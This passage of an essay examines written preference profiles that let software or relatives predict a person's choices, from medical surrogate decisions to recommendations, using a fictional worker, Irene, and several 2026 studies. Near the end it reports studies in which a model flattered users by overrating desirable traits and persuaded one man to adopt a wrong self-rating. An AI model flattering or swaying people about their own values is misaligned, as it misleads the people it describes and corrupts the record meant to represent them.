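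The kidney results suggest that GPT-4 learnt something about individuals from the extra choices, but that most of its success didn't depend on them. A single choice reveals little about a person, so GPT-4 probably scored 75.5 percent with one choice largely because almost anyone would judge some kidneys better than others. In both studies, the researchers generated the patients' choices from statistical models of real answers, and these simulated patients may be easier to predict than people who are frightened or change their minds. GPT-4 is also an old model, so newer ones may need fewer examples to do as well.

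A P4 project at the National University of Singapore has an early prototype that applies a person's priorities to new medical scenarios and shows which values led to each recommendation. The project reports that the prototype agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time, a figure that would be more informative with a baseline for comparison. Showing people the values used gives them a chance to object while they still can.

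### Whether a personal predictor would add anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 can't do what its supporters want. Her argument has two branches:

1. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the surrogate and doctors should read those statements. Training a model on them hides when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether they were joking.
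2. If the records contain no such statements, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing. It is then no more personal than the original predictor, but looks as if it is.

The second branch carries a serious risk. A P4 trained on Irene's messages might produce a convincing answer in her style even if she had never written about illness, and her brother could easily take it as her own view. If a statistical model instead reported what 70 percent of similar women wanted, he would at least know that the evidence came from other people.

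The first branch is less convincing, because evidence doesn't always come as a single relevant statement. Irene might never have mentioned feeding tubes, but she might have refused help after an operation, complained about a friend's long stay in hospital and left a care home visit in tears. None of these settles the question, and a relative might not notice that they suggest the same answer. A model might detect this, because it can combine many weak clues. Marchegiani could reply that the model would still be relying on how such clues go together in other people. That is true, but a human reader also learns from other people what it might mean when someone leaves a care home in tears.

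Replying to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) agree that only experiments can settle how accurate a P4 would be. They cite Park and colleagues' interview study as encouraging, but its score of about 85 percent includes answers the model could have guessed. Medical predictions are also unusually hard to check, because a patient who dies can't confirm that the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing how well predictors and surrogates predict the hypothetical choices of healthy people and, where possible, the choices of people about to lose capacity.

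Marchegiani would rather use software to find what the patient actually said. Her proposed "patient preference retriever" would search the patient's records and quote relevant passages, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. For Irene, it might find her remark that she wouldn't want a week on a feeding tube, but also a message to her brother two years later saying a friend had "got her life back" after three months on one. Her brother and the doctors would still have to decide which to follow, and he might give more weight to whichever one he wanted to believe.

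## Checking and repairing a profile

While Irene can still answer for herself, anyone can look for mistakes in her profile by comparing predictions with what she says. A check of ten decisions is little work:

1. Someone other than the profile's writer lists ten decisions that the profile should settle, including one or two rare but serious ones. The writer would tend to pick decisions that the profile already covers.
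2. Irene answers before she sees any predictions, and again a few weeks later. If she changes an answer, another decision replaces that one.
3. A reader who doesn't know her predicts her answers from the profile alone.
4. Several colleagues answer for themselves, and their most common answers serve as the baseline.
5. The tester traces each miss to Irene, the writer or the reader.

The results might look like this:

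| Would she... | Most colleagues | Reader | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| back up a false story about a dented van? | No | No | No |
| take a better-paid job two hours away? | Yes | No | No |
| borrow a colleague's holiday cottage for free? | Yes | No | No |
| lend her brother £500? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| report her own stock error if nobody had noticed? | No | Yes | Yes |
| pay extra for a car with a smarter badge? | No | No | No |
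| cover a shift for someone whose child is ill? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| tell her aunt with dementia that her husband is dead? | No | Yes | No |
| have the flu vaccine her doctor offers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| stay on a feeding tube for good if she couldn't swallow? | Yes | Yes | No |

The reader got seven of the ten decisions right. Choosing the most common answer each time would have got six, missing the distant job, the cottage, the stock error and the feeding tube. A lead of one is hardly any evidence that the profile helps. Even if the ten decisions were a random sample of those Irene faces, a score of seven would fit a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. A reader who is right 60 percent of the time would score seven or more in 38 percent of such tests. Ten decisions are useful for finding faults in the profile, but telling 70 percent accuracy from 60 with reasonable confidence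 would take roughly 180.

Irene had never mentioned her aunt to the interviewer, so neither the writer nor the reader could have known about that exception. She had talked about feeding tubes, but the writer left that out of the profile. The reader got the vaccine wrong by making too much of her distrust of people who claim to know what is good for others. A second reader with the same profile correctly predicted that she would accept it.

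Tests of AI assistants sort errors similarly. *AlpsBench* (2026) separates failures to extract information about a user from failures to update, retrieve or use it. In *BenchPreS* (2026), ten models could all repeat every preference in their stored profiles. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from applying preferences in the wrong context, which a longer profile would not correct.

After any repair, the tester needs new decisions, because the profile may now contain the answers to the old ones.

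### Editing by the person

Irene can correct the profile herself, but this helps only if the reader acts on the correction. Zhou and colleagues tested this with film recommendations. They added a sentence to a profile, a request for more or less of some topic, then ranked 100 films, half of which contained that topic. They measured how often a film with the topic ranked above one without it.

When a small language model scored the films, asking for more of a topic moved the ranking in the right direction for 89 of 94 topics, and asking for less moved it in the right direction for 76. The average change was only 4.8 percentage points for requests for more and 2.7 for requests for less. Requests about genres changed the ranking more than requests about the subjects of content warnings, and asking for no films in which the dog dies changed it by about 0.1 points.

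The model often lacked the information to identify which films a request applied to. When the researchers added that information to the film descriptions, the average changes grew to 13.0 and 16.8 points. Irene could have the same trouble if she asked an assistant to avoid employers who cheat their staff, because the assistant would need information about which employers do.

A second recommender, which compared the profile and the films as vectors, showed more of a topic when asked for less of it. Mentioning a topic, even negatively, seems to have made the profile's vector more similar to those of films about it. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, probably because the rewrite removed statements that contradicted the request. A person would have to reread the whole profile to do the same.

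Meta's *CLEAR* shows how much engineering an effective edit can take. Guo and colleagues store people's corrections separately from the system's guesses, so that later guesses can't overwrite them. On Instagram, the average user received a matching video on the same day for 79.6 percent of the interests they added. Many of these videos would have appeared anyway, since switching off everything that acts on added interests lowered a nearly identical measure by only 33.5 percentage points in a randomised experiment.

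That gain required changing how the system finds videos, how it ranks them and which positions it reserves. People liked videos matched to their stated interests more often than other recommendations (11.6 versus 9.9 percent), but they skipped the matched videos slightly more often and spent 10 percent less time on them.

Other systems hardly respond to edits to a profile, as the reproduction study's test with a romance profile and a crime profile showed. Irene can check whether her system responds by asking it the same question before and after she changes a line.

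### Asking where the profile is silent

If Irene never thinks to mention the exception for her aunt, editing won't reveal it, so somebody has to ask. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested whether language models can discover such unstated preferences. One model played a user with a request, such as restaurants to try in Mumbai, and one to three hidden preferences. A second model, the assistant, could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns, and drafted a full answer after each reply. A third model judged whether each draft satisfied every hidden preference, and the conversation ended when a draft did.

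The table shows the range of success rates across four small models:

| Topic | One hidden preference | Three hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants while travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

These figures are rough because each topic had only ten simulated users, and the judge followed its instructions in 74 percent of conversations, according to three other models. The study also doesn't report how often an answer would have passed without any questions, so the high scores on medical care may partly reflect preferences that any sensible answer would satisfy. The four models tested are also far less capable than current ones.

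The conversations still suggest asking broad questions before specific ones. The user who wanted restaurants in Mumbai avoided spicy food. One model learned this on its third turn by asking about dietary restrictions. Another asked about regions, then dishes, then festivals, and reached the subject only on its fifth turn. An interviewer should likewise ask Irene whether she treats some people differently before asking for details about her brother.

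In one version of the text-summarising test, the simulated user could comment on a draft instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rates rose from 64–80 percent to 98–100 percent. The researchers consider this much effort unrealistic for everyday requests, but it is reasonable for a profile that Irene might use for years. She could comment in the same way if she were shown the ten predictions and asked what is wrong with them.

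Each question also takes the person's time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this with a simple model in which people belong to one of two types with opposite tastes, and each person occasionally departs from their type. An assistant can ask about some tastes and must guess the rest, and each question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess.

Suppose an assistant must get ten tastes right, 90 percent of people are of the common type, and everyone departs from their type on one taste in ten. If the assistant asks nothing and assumes the common type, it will make one mistake for most people but nine for someone of the rare type. Asking two questions would cut the rare person's expected mistakes to about two but barely reduce everyone else's. On average, therefore, asking nothing is better, though it leaves people with unusual tastes worse off.

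A wrong guess about a feeding tube does far more harm than an unnecessary question, so the same calculation favours asking Irene about it even if her answer will probably be the usual one. When the interviewer asked about her aunt, Irene explained that her aunt would grieve afresh at the news each morning and forget it by lunch. This reason applies to more cases than the fact about her aunt alone.

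### Keeping examples or a vector beside the text

Some information is easier to show than to describe. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, combined written profiles with people's latest purchases. Like Wu and colleagues, they trained the profile writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding profiles that were enough to pick out the person's next purchase from a list.

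A second reward came from another model, which converted products into vectors and converted each profile into two vectors, one from the profile alone and one from the profile together with the person's last ten purchases. The reward was higher when the profile's vectors were close to the product the person bought next and far from other products. It was also higher when that product was closer to this person's vectors than to other people's.

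The researchers trained the writer on clothing purchases, then used the vectors to rank 100 candidates for the next item. The table shows how often the right item ranked in the top ten, which would happen 10 percent of the time if the order were random.

| Items | Full history | Last ten | Profile | Profile and last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 17.5% | 16.8% | 26.6% | 30.6% |
| Books | 25.6% | 21.5% | 46.6% | 51.6% |
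| Electronics | 20.9% | 17.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| Sports goods | 25.4% | 24.6% | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| Places reviewed on Google | 24.2% | 34.2% | 36.7% | 43.6% |

The combination was best every time, although for electronics and sports goods it was only slightly better than the profile alone. Training the vector model as well raised the score in four of the five areas. For clothing, the score rose from 30.6 to 40.6 percent.

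Examples helped more with predicting star ratings. With the profile alone, a language model was wrong by an average of 1.5 to 1.8 stars, depending on the area. With the last ten purchases, it was wrong by 1.0 to 1.3, and with both, by 0.9 to 1.1. The profiles had probably left out how generously people rate, which is obvious from ten ratings.

For Irene, the equivalent would be to list two or three of her past decisions beside each general statement. What she tells her aunt, for example, would qualify the sentence about honesty better than the word "usually" would. But examples take up space, and they reveal particular events and other people's business. A vector would take less space, but Irene couldn't check it.

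### Marking uncertainty and handing decisions back

A profile can also show how far to trust each line. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to record what the user said in support of each preference and omit any preference without support. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives each possible preference a probability and has the assistant ask a question to settle the doubtful ones. For a written profile, plain labels such as "she said", "guessed from her shifts" and "not asked" are probably enough. They also keep the reader from assuming that a person doesn't care about something just because she never mentioned it.

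The reader then needs a rule for when to stop guessing. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a common rule: a program acts if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. Suppose Irene's reader was at least 80 percent confident about six of the ten decisions and right about five of those. With a threshold of 80 percent, it would have made those six decisions and asked her about the other four. It would have been wrong about 17 percent of the decisions it made, instead of 30 percent.

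The threshold for acting without asking should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong shift swap is as annoying to Irene as five interruptions, an assistant should act only when it is more than 80 percent sure. If wrongly resigning from her job is as bad as a thousand interruptions, the assistant would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure, so in practice it should always ask.

This works only if the reader's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the reader is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. If the vaccine prediction was one of the six confident ones, the rule would not have caught that mistake. A clearer sentence in the profile might have prevented it. So might a program that selected relevant values, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method does, and left out the line about distrust.

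### What a fuller profile puts at risk

All these repairs tend to make a profile longer, which exposes more personal information. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories they studied without an explicit request. About 7 percent contained information that European law specially protects, most often about health, and 54 percent of the participants had at least one such memory.

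Accuracy doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports that when people felt uncomfortable about a correct inference, 65 percent of their explanations were that the information was sensitive or private. If Irene's manager learned from an accurate profile that she won't move away from her brother, the manager could use that to refuse her a pay rise.

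A profile may also change what people believe about themselves. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A model then filled in Schwartz's questionnaire for each of them. One man had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree that he didn't really think about it.

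The model had treated people's not mentioning something as indifference to it, and its fluent reasoning made the error persuasive. Irene might likewise accept a statement that she was indifferent to religion, even if she had simply never discussed it. Even so, in a blind comparison, 75 percent of participants preferred the chart from their own questionnaire answers to the model's chart.

People are sometimes right to change their minds after reading a profile. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had 20 office workers rate their own communication habits and compare those ratings with a model's, which came with excerpts from their meetings and messages. People adopted the model's rating in 7.5 percent of 411 reviews and chose a rating between the two in 10 percent. Some had forgotten things they did, such as making colleagues laugh. But the model tended to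 overrate desirable traits such as being precise, so some people may have accepted flattery. Having Irene answer first, then showing her the evidence for each line, makes it easier to tell whether she is correcting her answer or being swayed by the profile.

True statements in a profile can go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5 percent of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

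The researchers then tested 25 models on conversations with simulated users, who mentioned an event in their lives but not how it had changed their preferences. When wrong, every model chose the outdated preference more often than chance would explain. The best model correctly answered 52.8 percent of all the questions, which the researchers had selected to be hard. Two of the newest models became 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate when the researchers added one sentence stating the change in preference.

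That repair is easy if somebody remembers to make it. If Irene's brother married and no longer relied on her, the line about his dependence would be wrong, and predictions about the distant job and her overtime might be wrong too. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *STALE* that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. Someone should therefore date the profile and reread all of it after a major event, not just the line that has obviously changed.

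### The case for a short, readable profile

A long record and a trained vector would probably predict Irene's next shift swap better than a page of text. The extra accuracy may well be worth having for choosing films, since a bad suggestion does her little harm. For decisions she might want to dispute, it matters more that she can read what the decision was based on.

A profile can contain mistakes that only the person it describes can catch. When Meta's users reviewed the interests that *CLEAR* displayed, they rated about 88.5 percent accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent were things they had watched without being interested in them. The viewing record was accurate in those cases, so a more accurate model of their viewing would have repeated the error.

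A short text is also easier to keep up to date, to take to another service and to read in a hospital corridor. After the check, Irene's profile might gain these lines:

> She would not tell a painful truth to someone who can't remember it. She follows her doctor's advice on vaccines. She would accept a feeding tube for a month if she was likely to eat again, but not a permanent one. She turns down most Sunday shifts (reason not recorded). Ask her before agreeing to anything that changes where she lives or works. This profile was checked with Irene in December 2026.

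The profile is now about 150 words long, and not every reader needs all of it. The depot's software could work from the lines about favours, Sundays and when to ask. The sentence about feeding tubes belongs in the copy that her brother and her doctor keep.
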